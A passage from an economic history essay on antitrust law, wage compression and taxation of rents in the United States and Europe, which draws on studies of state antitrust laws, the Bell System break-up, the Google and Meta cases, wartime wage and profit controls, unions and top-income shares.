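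| Clayton Act, 1914 | Banned specific practices, including some price discrimination and mergers that substantially reduced competition | Probably little, since both parties wanted clearer rules |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, 1914 | Created an agency to act against "unfair methods of competition" | Probably little, for the same reason |

The Democrats used the income tax to replace revenue from the tariff, as Peel had done in 1842. Only a small minority of households paid it at first, but it let the government take part of a rent without proving that anyone had broken the law. Congress passed the antitrust laws of 1914, mostly by large majorities. Lamoreaux attributes them to the failure of cases such as the one against the meatpackers, and to worries that judges would find too many restraints of trade reasonable.

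### What customers and workers got

A fall in a trust's share price doesn't show how much customers gained. In the monopoly example, cutting the price from £14 to £13 costs the seller £100, less than 3 percent of its profit, but saves buyers £650. A small fall in share prices could therefore accompany a large gain for customers. It could also mean that investors expected legal bills and years of uncertainty, which wouldn't help customers.

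Share prices can sometimes show how investors expected a trust's customers to fare, if those customers are companies too. Baker and colleagues cite Mullin and colleagues, who found in 1995 that the shares of US Steel's customers rose strongly after the government sued the company in 1911, presumably because investors expected cheaper steel. The government eventually lost that case. Share prices don't measure the gains or losses of families who bought lamp oil or men who worked in the refineries. A trust's own shares would fall by the same amount whether it lost $1 million a year to lower prices or to higher wages, so they can't show whether customers or workers gained.

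## Comparisons of states and industries: what antitrust changed

Records of jobs, wages and factories come closer than share prices to showing who gained from antitrust. American states passed antitrust laws at different times, so researchers can compare the states. Iowa passed the first in 1888, 13 states had one before Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, and 39 had passed one by 1940.

### Who wanted the state laws

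Most accounts start with farmers. The earliest laws came mainly from the Midwest, where farmers needed railways to carry their grain and railway-owned elevators to store it, and thought both overcharged them. Cattle farmers complained that the Chicago meatpackers held down the price of their animals. But Schaller reports that historians have never agreed on who drove the movement. Some think the farmers had no real grievance and were lobbying for favours. Others think the main role belonged to small-town businesses that were losing customers to larger and cheaper competitors, much like the oil refiners who pressed for the case against Standard Oil. Others point to public anger at Standard Oil and the Whiskey Trust, which politicians had to answer whether or not monopoly was growing.

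Economic historians disagree about whether the railways treated farmers worse over time. One found that freight rates fell between the 1860s and the 1890s, but that crop prices fell about as fast, so shipping took as large a share of a farmer's income as before. Another found that real rates fell until the early 1880s and then levelled off or rose, in which case farmers may have protested because conditions had stopped improving.

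Votes are less informative here than they were for the Corn Laws, because hardly anyone voted against state antitrust laws. The Texas legislature passed its 1889 law unanimously, and its House passed a new one in 1903 by 103 votes to 2. The exemptions are more informative, because unions and farmers evidently had some influence over the wording. At least 13 states exempted labour unions, and at least 11 exempted farming, so farmers could go on setting prices together.

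### Thirty-nine laws and the factory census

Schaller measured the effects with 20 manufacturing censuses taken between 1850 and 1940, which give figures for each industry in each state. As in the study of English wheat parishes, she used difference-in-differences, comparing an industry in a state that passed an antitrust law with the same industry in states that had not yet passed one or never did. She also used a 1904 directory of trusts to identify the industries with at least one trust. These industries accounted for about 59 percent of all manufacturing revenue.

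The number of establishments rose by about 10 percent after a state passed its antitrust law. The whole increase came from industries without a trust, where the number rose by about 16 percent. An establishment is a single workplace, so the increase could mean new firms or more plants for existing ones. In those industries the number of owners per establishment fell by 17 percent, which suggests that existing owners opened most of the new plants. This evidence is weak, though, because the census counted owners only from 1900, when most of the states had already passed their laws.

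If the laws had made industries more competitive, profits should have fallen, and employment and the labour share should have risen. Profits and employment didn't change noticeably. Wages grew, but sales grew faster, so the labour share fell by about 4 percent, or 7 percent in industries with trusts. A factory that had paid $20 in wages out of every $100 of sales would then pay $19.20, or $18.60 if its industry had a trust.

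Schaller concludes that the laws may have strengthened the dominant firms. Her results better support the weaker claim that the laws didn't reduce the trusts' rents. Her measure of profit doesn't subtract the cost of equipment, so the money that workers missed out on may have been monopoly profit, or it may have paid for machinery. She found no gain in productivity, which counts somewhat against the machinery explanation.

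Most of the laws banned agreements between separate companies but left mergers alone, so they required little of a trust that had already merged. Some states did hurt trusts, as when Texas collected more than $1.6 million from a Standard Oil affiliate in a single case. But Schaller found little difference between states that enforced their laws strongly and states that didn't. No complete record of state lawsuits survives, so she measured enforcement by how often newspapers mentioned the state's antitrust law, per resident. This measure is rough because an editorial complaining that nobody enforced the law counts as much as a report of a trial. She also scored the laws on 19 features, such as the size of the fines, and found that stricter laws went with higher profits and a lower labour share.

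### Lawsuits against local cartels

Modern evidence on lawsuits suggests the opposite. In *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity*, Babina, Barkai and colleagues (2024) collected all 3,055 antitrust suits that the Justice Department filed between 1971 and 2018. In 42 percent of them, the government alleged bid-rigging, in which companies agree in advance who will win a contract. To compare states with and without suits, they kept only local cases in industries that serve nearby customers, such as waste collection. They also excluded mergers and counted only the first suit against an industry in each state, which left 470 suits. If the government had sued waste companies in Louisiana, for example, they compared waste collection there with waste collection in states without a suit.

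Employment in the targeted industries rose by 5.4 percent and business formation by 4.1 percent, and the gains lasted for decades. Total pay rose more than employment, so average wages went up, and the labour share rose by 3.5 percent. Sales grew by less than employment, and the increase was not statistically significant. Babina and colleagues infer that the firms produced more and charged less, which would mean customers gained too.

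| | Schaller | Babina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | A state passed a law | The federal government sued particular firms |
| Industries | Manufacturing | Local services and trades |
| Period | 1850 to 1940 | 1970s to 2010s |
| Employment | No clear change | Up 5.4 percent |
| Labour share | Down 4 percent | Up 3.5 percent |

The type of industry probably explains much of the difference. Factories sold across state lines, so a law in one state had limited power over prices that depended on producers elsewhere, whereas one lawsuit can reach every firm that collects rubbish in a city. Case selection also matters. The Justice Department sues where it has evidence of a cartel and expects to win, while a state law applies to every industry, including those with no cartel to break. Because the department already selects its cases this way, doubling the number of suits would probably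 not double the gains.

The period may also matter, since federal prosecutors in the 1970s had a specialised Antitrust Division, created in 1919. Weak enforcement is an obvious explanation for Schaller's results. Her newspaper test doesn't support it, but the test may be too rough to detect it.

Neither study gives much reason for optimism about nationally dominant firms, such as AI developers. Babina and colleagues had to exclude these firms because when a company sells in every state, there is no unaffected state to use as a comparison.

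Amorim Cabaço and Ravn (2025), in *Antitrust, Market Power, and U.S. Macroeconomic Outcomes*, studied large companies. They gathered more than 6,300 federal cases since the mid-1950s and used the share prices of the listed companies involved to measure antitrust pressure on the economy. When that pressure rose, firms' mark-ups over cost fell. National output and real wages fell and unemployment rose after cases about conduct, such as price-fixing, but output and wages rose after merger cases. These results are less reliable than a comparison between states, because the study covers the whole country and has no similar economy without the lawsuits to compare it with. Anything that both prompted lawsuits and slowed the economy would produce the same pattern.

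### Opening Bell's patents, then splitting Bell

Researchers have mostly studied nationally dominant firms one at a time because there are so few. One of them, AT&T's Bell System, went through two different antitrust remedies. In the 1970s it provided more than 85 percent of both local and long-distance telephone service, and made 82 percent of the country's telephone equipment.

A 1949 antitrust suit against Bell ended in a 1956 settlement that left the company whole but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared how often later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents owned by other companies. Other companies' follow-on inventions rose by 17 percent in the first five years, mostly thanks to small and young firms. All of the increase was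 outside telecommunications. In that industry, rivals could use Bell's inventions but had few customers for the equipment they made, because Bell's local telephone companies bought from Bell's own factories and could refuse to connect anyone else's devices.

The Justice Department sued again in 1974 over those refusals. AT&T settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 its local telephone business became seven independent regional companies. They had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in the technologies Bell had worked on with patents in similar technologies it hadn't. Patenting by American inventors in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent relative to the others, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 percent, or about 1,065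 extra patents a year from 1982 to 1990.

Many people had feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Laboratories, where researchers had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Bell's patenting fell by 24 percent, or about 107 patents a year, but the number of its most important patents held steady. Patenting by other companies rose by more than Bell's fell. Research spending in the industry also jumped, so firms don't seem to have just filed more patents for the same inventions.

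AT&T's shareholders received stock in the regional companies, as Standard Oil's had in 1911, so at first the same people owned all the companies. Competition increased anyway, probably because the decree separated the buyers of equipment from its main manufacturer and required them to treat suppliers alike. The share of equipment that the local companies bought from AT&T's factories fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. The number of companies making telephone apparatus rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

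Watzinger and Schnitzer applied a similar test to the Standard Oil case and found that patenting in oil technologies rose by about 15 percent after 1911. This fits the history of Burton's refining process, which went ahead only once his company was independent. The increase is compatible with Crandall's finding that output and prices hardly changed, since a new process can take years to reach customers. Patent counts don't show who received the money from the inventions.

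### The argument that size helped

Creanza (2025), in *Factories of Ideas?*, reaches a more favourable view of big companies. He studied the merger wave that produced the trusts and compared the merged companies with unmerged firms in the same technical field. For the years before each merger, he added up the patents of all the firms involved so that pooling them would not look like growth.

Merged companies that already held patents went from about two new patents a year to about eight. Their breakthroughs, meaning patents that differed from earlier ones and influenced later ones, rose roughly sixfold from a very low base. Research laboratories seem to be the main reason. Merged companies were 16 percentage points more likely to set one up, and about half of the gain in breakthroughs came from inventors who lived within 50 kilometres of one. Inventors also became more productive when they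 joined a company with a laboratory, so these companies were not merely hiring the best people.

Creanza estimates that the merger wave raised the number of breakthroughs nationwide by 13 percent between 1905 and 1940. In fields close to science, such as chemistry and electronics, breakthroughs rose by about 30 percent, including at companies that had not merged. In other fields, they fell by nearly 7 percent.

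These mergers made companies larger and gave them more market power, and Creanza's method can't separate the effects of the two. A large company with strong rivals might have built the same laboratory. The merged companies also worked under the threat of prosecution for nearly all of that period, so his result is not evidence about what they would have done without antitrust law.

Creanza's findings are compatible with those on Bell. A large company can afford research that small ones can't, and it can also stop others from using or selling what they invent. AI is expensive and close to science, so his results would favour large AI developers. The Bell results would apply if a developer controlled something its competitors needed, such as compute, and refused to supply it fairly.

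### Google and Meta

American judges have recently had to choose between these remedies again. The government has asked them to break up three large technology businesses and lost each time.

| Case | What the government wanted | What the judge decided | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search | Sale of the Chrome browser | September 2025: no sale, but no exclusive distribution deals, and some data for rivals | Both sides have appealed |
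| Google, advertising | Sale of its ad exchange and the software publishers use to sell space | September 2026: no sale, but open connections to rivals and no favouring of its own services | Google has appealed |
| Meta | Reversal of its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | November 2025: no illegal monopoly, so no remedy | The Federal Trade Commission has appealed |

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. His remedy let Google keep paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine, as long as the deals weren't exclusive. Government lawyers asked the appeals court to reverse that part, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that otherwise Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's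 *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole verdict overturned. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

The advertising case resembles Bell's more closely. Google runs both the software that websites use to sell their advertising space and the exchange where advertisers bid for it. The court found that Google had illegally tied the two. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order a sale. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists her reasons. A sale would be complicated, courts don't usually order one in tying cases, the government had no committed buyer, and rules on data and connections could do the same job. The judge also thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising.

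Google must now connect both products to Prebid, an open-source bidding system, and send live bids to competing software. The rules last six years, although the government had asked for fifteen. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief". Montoya considers the rules a good first step but notes that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair practice with another. The European Commission said only a partial sale would fix the same conduct (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

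The plaintiffs had also proposed that Google pay half its revenue from the two products into a fund. The fund would have helped publishers switch and paid for an independent body to run the software. Antitrust remedies usually try to shrink a rent, but this one would have returned part of it to the customers who had paid it. Because the software is staying at Google, the fund is no longer needed to pay for an independent body. Publishers are pursuing damages in separate suits, which Google has asked a New York court to pause while it appeals.

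ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, gained 45 percent in value in the year after the search ruling. The gain is weak evidence about the remedy's effect, because over a whole year enthusiasm for AI probably moved the price more than the court did.

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta failed at an earlier stage. Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta had no monopoly by 2025, whether or not it had one when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp, because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. In October the Commission asked the appeals court to reinstate the case. On appeal, Meta argues that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of what people see in Facebook's news feed and 5 percent on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

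In both Google cases, judges treated AI as a possible source of competition for Google, although Google is a leading AI developer. Mehta did extend his ban on exclusive deals to Google's AI assistant, Gemini. The courts have also been slow. The government filed the search case in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and its trials against Amazon and Apple have not yet begun.

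## Wage and tax records: the American settlement of the 1940s and 1950s

In 1940 an American man at the 90th percentile of earnings made about 4.3 times as much as one at the 10th percentile. By 1950 the ratio was 2.9. Goldin and Margo (1992), in *The Great Compression*, measured this fall (from 1.45 to 1.06 in logarithms) and found that the gap had returned to its 1940 level by the late 1980s. State antitrust laws had failed to raise the labour share, and federal lawsuits raised it in one local trade at a time. Within a few years in the 1940s, the government controlled wages, taxed profits and protected unions at nearly every large employer.

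### Wartime controls on wages and profits

President Franklin Roosevelt created the National War Labor Board in January 1942 to settle disputes between employers and unions, which had promised not to strike. Its members came from unions, business and the public, and it also controlled wages. From July 1942 it generally limited raises to 15 percent above January 1941 pay, to match the rise in living costs, but it let the lowest-paid workers have more. Someone who earned 40 cents an hour in January 1941, for example, could get more than the 46 cents that the formula allowed. The board's rulings also tended to narrow pay gaps between factories in the same industry, according to *Unions and the Great Compression of Wage Inequality in the United States* (Collins and Niemesh, 2018).

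In return for unions' promise not to strike, the board often ruled that workers who had joined a union must stay in it for the length of the contract. Unions could also enrol new workers automatically at firms with defence contracts and deduct dues from their pay. In Olson's theory, a rational worker will let others pay for a union that raises everyone's wages. Automatic enrolment largely removed that problem. In opinion polls, the share of households with a union member roughly doubled between 1941 and 1945.

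Congress introduced an excess profits tax in 1940 and raised the rate to 90 percent in 1942. A company could define its normal profit as 95 percent of its average for 1936 to 1939 or as a set return on its invested capital, and it paid the tax on anything above that. By the first method, a company that averaged $1 million before the war and earned $3 million in 1943 would have had $2.05 million of excess profit and paid about $1.85 million of it in tax. The government promised to return a tenth of the tax after the war.

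Schwerhoff and colleagues would tax rents heavily only where the tax office can separate them from ordinary profit. Pre-war profit was a crude dividing line, because a company that already earned a large rent in 1936 could go on earning it without having it counted as excess. Under the same rule, if an AI developer had lost money for years, nearly all its later profit would count as excess, including the part that repaid its spending on training, unless the developer could choose the method based on invested capital.

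A 1942 law also let the military departments reopen contracts and take back profits they judged excessive. Nobody knew in advance what a new bomber would cost once a factory had built hundreds, so a price that looked fair at signing could turn out far too high.

The tax rules moved some profit to workers almost by accident. Levy and Temin (2007) explain in *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America* that the Revenue Act of 1942 did not count spending on pensions and health insurance as profit, and the War Labor Board did not count it as wages. A company paying the 90 percent rate gave up only about 10 cents of after-tax profit for each dollar it spent on health insurance. Employers accepted these benefits reluctantly, mostly hoping to keep unions out.

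### The 91 percent tax rate and what people paid

The top income tax rate rose from 25 to 63 percent under President Hoover, to 79 percent in 1936 and to 94 percent in 1944. For most of the 1950s it was 91 percent, but a married couple paid that rate only on income above $400,000, which very few people had. Long-term capital gains, the profits from selling shares or other property, were taxed at no more than about 25 percent. A couple already earning $400,000 would keep $9,000 of another $100,000 in salary, but about $75,000 of a $100,000 gain on shares. This gave owners a strong reason to leave profits in their companies and let the shares rise in value. As a group, the richest 1 percent paid well under a third of their income in federal income tax.

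The high rates may still have held down top salaries, because a company gains little from giving a raise when the executive keeps 9 percent of it. Levy and Temin cite an estimate that executives would have earned 35 percent more in the 1950s and 1960s under the tax rates of 2000. But executive pay did not jump when Congress cut the top rate sharply in 1964, and top incomes kept growing quickly when Congress raised the rate in the early 1990s.

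Levy and Temin conclude that public disapproval also restrained pay and prices. In 1962 President Kennedy attacked US Steel at a press conference for raising prices soon after he persuaded its union to accept a moderate wage deal, and the company withdrew the increase. Wartime polls fit this explanation less well. In 1945, people told Gallup that labour had gained more than its fair share during the war and that businessmen deserved more credit.

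Companies also paid a tax of about half their profits, which owners couldn't avoid by leaving the money in the company. The government set prices in industries such as telephones, railways and electricity. Phenomenal World's *After Antitrust* (2025), an opinion essay, puts these industries at a quarter of the economy and argues that price regulation, taxes and unions did far more for equality than antitrust. Its main evidence is that regulation and equality came in the same decades, which is weak support. But wage and tax records would not show some gains from regulation, such as lower phone bills. Under regulation, the Bell System charged businesses and the wealthy high prices for long-distance calls and used the profits to keep local calls cheap.

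### The Wagner Act and the General Motors contract

The Wagner Act of 1935 gave most private employees the right to organise and required employers to bargain with their unions. The Supreme Court upheld it five to four in 1937. Union membership rose from about 11 percent of jobs outside farming in the late 1930s to about 30 percent in the early 1950s. Rival union federations exaggerated their membership, which inflated these counts. One federation privately concluded in 1942 that its official figure was twice the real one.

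By 1948 General Motors had begun a $3.5 billion expansion, and its head, Charles Wilson, expected the Cold War to keep prices rising, which could set off a strike at any time. Wilson offered the United Auto Workers (UAW) automatic raises. The union's leader, Walter Reuther, accepted them reluctantly because he thought the formula set them too low. The company and the union extended the arrangement in 1950.

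| Term | 1948 contract | 1950 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two years | Five years |
| Raises when consumer prices rise | Yes | Yes, on a better formula |
| Yearly raise for rising productivity | 2 percent | Higher than in 1948 |
| Pension | Not included | Company pension |
| Health insurance | Not included | Company pays half |

If prices rose 5 percent in a year, the 1948 terms would raise a worker's pay from $1.50 an hour to about $1.60. *Fortune* magazine named General Motors' 1950 contract the Treaty of Detroit and wrote that "GM may have paid a billion for peace but it got a bargain." The contract let the company plan production for five years without expecting a strike over pay. The company also kept control over investment, scheduling and model changes, and workers gave up the right to protest when managers reassigned them.

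A yearly raise of 2 percent gave workers all the productivity gains only if productivity grew by 2 percent. If it grew by 4 percent, the company could keep the difference or cut prices. In 1949, under the first contract, General Motors reported the highest profit an American company had ever made.

Customers may have paid for some of the raises. Ford had already agreed to pensions, and Chrysler gave in after an expensive strike. Once all three companies had similar labour costs, each could raise car prices with less fear of losing buyers to the others. Steel and rubber companies adopted similar pensions, and Levy and Temin report that many firms without unions roughly matched union terms.

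### How much of the narrowing unions explain

National figures show union membership rising as inequality fell, but the Depression, the war and the growth of high schools happened in the same years. The census never included a question about union membership, and the government's regular labour survey first included one in 1973, when unions were already in decline. Researchers have therefore had to find other ways to connect wages with membership.

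Collins and Niemesh compared 467 groups of neighbouring counties. They estimated each area's exposure to union growth from the share of its workers in each industry in 1940 and the national growth in that industry's union membership over the following years. For example, if 40 percent of an area's workers were in an industry where membership grew by 30 percentage points, and the rest were in one where it grew by 5, the area's exposure was 15 points. They used this estimate rather than actual local membership because workers may have joined unions in response to local changes in pay.

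More exposed areas had larger falls in wage inequality. Where exposure was 3.1 points higher, a typical difference between areas, the gap between high and low pay narrowed by an extra 32 percent of the average fall. This doesn't mean that unions caused 32 percent of the national fall, because the method only compares areas with each other. The gains were mostly in the lower half of the wage scale, and more exposed areas also had smaller increases in inequality up to 2000.

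The link held when Collins and Niemesh allowed for war contracts, military service, the minimum wage and the local level of schooling. In 83 cities with earlier data, exposure did not predict how inequality had changed between 1919 and 1939, so the more exposed places weren't already becoming more equal. But the estimates shrank by a quarter to a half when they left out farm labourers. Collins and Niemesh also couldn't separate the unions' effect from the War Labor Board's, because unions won many of their wartime gains through the board.

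Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, found the missing records of union membership in old opinion polls. Gallup had asked people since 1937 whether anyone in their household belonged to a union. The researchers combined more than 500 surveys, mostly Gallup's, containing about 980,000 answers. Gallup's early interviewers looked for likely voters and preferred pleasant neighbourhoods, so the researchers gave more weight to groups Gallup had reached too rarely, such as Black Southerners.

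Union households had incomes 10 to 20 percent higher than similar non-union households, and the advantage was larger for people with less schooling and for non-white families. Callaway and Collins found the same pattern in wage records for men in several cities around 1950. Unions also recruited the people who gained most. Around 1960, each extra year of schooling made someone about 5 percentage points less likely to live in a union household, compared with 2 or 3 points before 1943.

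Farber and colleagues estimated the effect on the Gini coefficient of family or individual incomes with several methods.

| Method | Share of the 1936–1968 fall in inequality due to unions | Share of the 1968–2014 rise due to their decline |
|---|---|---|
| Compare actual incomes with a population that has no union members | 24 percent | 10 percent |
| Compare years across the whole country | 35 percent | 21 percent |
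| Compare states over time | 14 to 17 percent | 12 to 15 percent |

The 24 percent estimate may be too low because it leaves out any effect on non-union workers, such as raises that employers gave to keep unions out. The 35 percent estimate includes the effects of anything else that rose and fell with union membership, and Farber and colleagues treat results from that method as an upper limit. On these figures, unions were a substantial cause of the fall in inequality, but other causes together accounted for more of it.

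The labour share is more relevant to whether owners lost rent than the spread of wages, which can narrow because low-paid workers gain at the expense of better-paid ones. Farber and colleagues compared states that gained many union members under the Wagner Act, or won many war contracts, with states that did not. A 10-point increase in union membership raised the labour share by 3.3 percentage points and cut the richest tenth's share of income by 6.2 points. Without Michigan, the home of the car industry, the effects were 2.3 and 5.6 points.

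Second World War contracts could have raised the labour share simply by creating factory jobs. During the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, much the same states won the contracts, but the government didn't require contractors to accept unions. Union membership and inequality changed no more in those states than elsewhere. This is good evidence that the Second World War's rules for unions mattered, although Farber and colleagues urge extreme caution in applying results from so unusual a period to other times.

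### War demand, schooling and immigration

Goldin and Margo gave the War Labor Board some of the credit for the narrowing of wages, but thought much of it came from supply and demand. War factories needed unskilled workers just as the number of educated workers was growing fast. High-school graduates were about 30 percent of the labour force in 1940, and as they became less scarce, employers had less reason to pay them a large premium. Goldin and Margo also found that wages were no more unequal in 1939 than in the late 1920s, so the narrowing did more than undo the effects of the Depression.

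This explains why clerks' pay moved closer to labourers' pay. It is less good at explaining why pay also narrowed among men with the same schooling and experience, as Goldin and Margo observed. Union contracts could have narrowed it by setting standard rates for each job. Pencavel, in *Wage Differentials, Bargaining Protocols, and Trade Unionism*, examined how contracts of the period handled raises and found that the most common pattern reduced inequality. If everyone gets 20 cents more, for example, a man on $2 goes from earning twice as much as a man on $1 to earning about 1.8 times as much.

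Schooling also changes slowly, so it may explain the sudden narrowing of wage gaps less well than it explains why they stayed small in the 1950s and 1960s, when many veterans had gone to college at the government's expense.

Congress had restricted immigration with quotas in 1921 and 1924, and the foreign-born share of the population fell from about 13 percent in 1920 to about 7 percent in 1950. Fewer newcomers competed for unskilled jobs. But the quotas came nearly twenty years before the compression, so they can't explain its timing. They may have strengthened the war's effect, because employers who suddenly needed labourers could not recruit them from Europe and had to pay more at home.

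These explanations are compatible. Scarce labour makes a strike more costly to the employer, and a union turns that advantage into a contract that can outlast the shortage. Pay gaps did not widen again after the government dissolved the War Labor Board at the end of 1945 and millions of men left the forces, which suggests that bargaining power mattered most for keeping the gains. *Top Earners and the Great Compression* (2024) still treats the causes and pace of the narrowing as open questions.

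### Who was left out

The Wagner Act did not cover farm workers, domestic servants or government employees. In the 1930s more than half of Black workers did farm or domestic work, so the law protected a far larger share of white workers than of Black workers. Levy and Temin note that the negotiators of the postwar contracts largely ignored Black workers and other minorities.

Polls from later years give a different impression. Farber and colleagues found that by about 1960 white people were roughly 10 percentage points less likely than others in the same state to live in a union household. The comparison within states matters because unions were weakest in the South, where a large part of the Black population lived. Membership also didn't guarantee equal treatment. The Journalist's Resource reports that dozens of local unions in the South stayed segregated after the war. Black workers who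 got into a union gained more from it than white members did, but the settlement reached many Black workers late and others not at all.

### The dispute over the richest 1 percent

Tax records are the main evidence on the very rich, because surveys rarely reach them. In 2003 the economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez used tax records to calculate income shares year by year. They estimated that the richest tenth received about 45 percent of income before the Second World War and about 33 percent by 1945. The share of the richest 1 percent, excluding capital gains, rose from 8.4 percent in 1960 to 17.6 percent in 2019.

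These figures are incomplete, since only 60 to 70 percent of national income appears on tax returns. The rest includes health insurance from employers, earnings inside pension funds, profits that companies keep, and income that people hide. In the 1940s and 1950s, high tax rates gave rich owners a reason to leave profits in their companies, so reported top incomes may have fallen further than actual ones.

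Researchers have to decide who received the missing income, and their results differ widely. For 2014, Auten and Splinter's *Top 1 Percent Income Shares* (2019) put the richest 1 percent's share at 13.1 percent, compared with 16.7 percent from the Congressional Budget Office and 21.5 percent from Piketty and Saez. Their later work, which covers the years since 1960, found a much smaller rise in top shares than earlier studies had. Equitable Growth's *New research doesn’t overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* summarises their result as showing that, after taxes and government benefits, the richest 1 percent had about the same share in 2019 as in the early 1960s.

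Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, replied that Auten and Splinter had misallocated some untaxed business income. In 2019 business partnerships deducted $589 billion from their taxable income for the wear and ageing of their assets, but government statisticians put the true figure at $178 billion. The $411 billion difference was income that the partners had legally received untaxed. According to Piketty and colleagues, Auten and Splinter's computer code assigned most of it to self-employed people such as farmers and Uber drivers. The richest 1 percent receive about 80 percent of taxable partnership income but only 15 percent of taxable income from sole proprietorships. Correcting this error, and a similar one for another type of company, would raise the income share of the richest 1 percent by about 2 percentage points.

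Iselin and Reck (2024), two economists from outside both teams, examined hidden income. Random tax audits miss about two-thirds of it, and they argue that Auten and Splinter's results depend on assuming that auditors find it as well among the rich as among everyone else. They estimate that this assumption reduced the growth in the top share by 0.46 points. In late 2023, before their critics published the point about partnerships, Auten and Splinter wrote that alternative assumptions changed their results little and that the flat trend after tax was robust (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023)).

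The objection about partnerships is strong because tax records show who owns them. Other parts of the dispute depend on choices that records can't settle, such as whose income to reduce when the government runs a deficit. The two sides have since turned to billionaires' taxes. Saez, Zucman and two colleagues estimated in 2025 that the 400 richest Americans paid a smaller share of their income in tax than the population as a whole. Splinter adjusted their figures and got a rate for the 400 that was 13 points higher than the overall rate, according to Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025).

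Both sides agree that income on tax returns has become much more concentrated. If Auten and Splinter are right about income after tax, taxes and benefits have largely made up for what workers lost in bargaining, at least as measured by the share of the richest 1 percent, but if Piketty and colleagues are right, much of the equality of the 1950s has been lost.

### How the settlement came apart

Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947 over President Truman's veto. It banned certain strikes and boycotts and let states outlaw contracts that required workers to join a union. Its immediate effect was small. Union membership held roughly steady as a share of jobs for about twenty years, and Farber and colleagues found no reliable effect of the state laws on membership.

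The larger change came in the 1970s, when productivity growth collapsed and prices rose fast. Levy and Temin argue that the arrangements had lasted because they raised incomes for most groups. Between 1950 and 1973, the typical pay of middle-aged men with only a high school education rose by 94 percent after inflation, while median pay among the richest 1 percent rose by 35 percent. When growth stopped, many economists blamed unions, regulation and high taxes. A crisis can help to create such a settlement, as the Depression did, or help to end it, as the slump of the 1970s did.

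In 1978 opponents in the Senate blocked a bill to update labour law with a 19-day filibuster, prolonging debate to prevent a vote. The bill had passed the House by 257 votes to 163 and had majority support in the Senate, but employers campaigned hard against it, and its supporters failed six times to get the 60 votes needed to end the debate. In 1981 President Reagan cut the top tax rate on income other than pay from 70 to 50 percent and dismissed the striking air traffic controllers. High interest rates then pushed up the dollar, which hurt the exporting factories where unions were strongest. Union membership among private employees fell from 23 percent in 1979 to 16 percent in 1985 and about 6 percent by 2020.

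| Part of the settlement | Began | Ended or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Excess profits tax | 1940 | Congress repealed it in 1945 and revived a version from 1950 to 1953 |
| War Labor Board wage rules | 1942 | The government dissolved the board in 1945 |
| Top income tax rate above 80 percent | 1940 | Congress cut it in 1964 |
| Contracts tying pay to prices and productivity | 1948 | Employers broke the pattern in the 1980s |
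| Widespread union membership | After 1937 | Private membership fell steeply after 1979 |

The emergency measures lasted four or five years, while the measures that depended on workers' organisations lasted more than thirty. Levy and Temin divided the pay of the typical full-time worker by average output per worker. This ratio stayed fairly steady from 1950 to the late 1970s, then fell from 0.60 in 1980 to 0.43 in 2005. Trade and technology probably explain part of the fall, because they reduced demand for factory workers. But the typical male college graduate's pay also fell behind productivity, which suggests that a lack of schooling was not the main cause.

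Companies expanded employee health insurance to avoid wartime taxes and wage limits, and it outlasted the rest of the settlement. Most working-age Americans with private insurance still get it through a job, so workers who lose their jobs often lose their insurance too.

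## Comparisons between countries: tariffs, war taxes and postwar reforms

The United States went through the 1940s only once, so its wage and tax records can't show whether the settlement needed a war. Some groups of countries shared a shock, such as a collapse in grain prices, a world war or a military defeat, but then treated their owners differently. Comparing them helps separate what a crisis does by itself from what depends on other conditions.

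### Grain growers who kept their protection

Most of Europe moved towards free trade between the late 1820s and the late 1870s, according to *Agricultural Protection Growth in Europe* (2009). When cheap grain then arrived from the United States and Russia, Britain and Denmark kept their markets open, while Germany, France and Sweden returned to protection. Van Dijck and Truyts, in *The agricultural invasion and the political economy of agricultural trade policy*, place Belgium between these groups because it let grain in freely but protected livestock, dairy farming and food processing.

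Germany's parliament, the Reichstag, passed its tariff law in July 1879. The duty on wheat and rye was initially 10 marks a tonne, about 5 percent of the price of wheat. It rose to 30 marks in 1885 and 50 in 1887, when it was nearly a third of the price. France raised its grain duties in 1885 and 1887, and in 1892 the Méline tariff protected both farming and industry.

In Germany the main beneficiaries were the Junkers, the noble owners of large grain estates east of the river Elbe. They had supported free trade, but changed sides within a few years after wheat prices began to fall in 1875. *International Trade, Domestic Coalitions, and Liberty* (Gourevitch, 1977) explains how they got their way by looking at what each group stood to gain from each duty. The Junkers wanted a duty on grain but cheap industrial goods. Makers of iron and steel wanted a duty on metal but cheap food, which kept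 wages down. Germany adopted high duties on both, although no group in this scheme wanted that combination.

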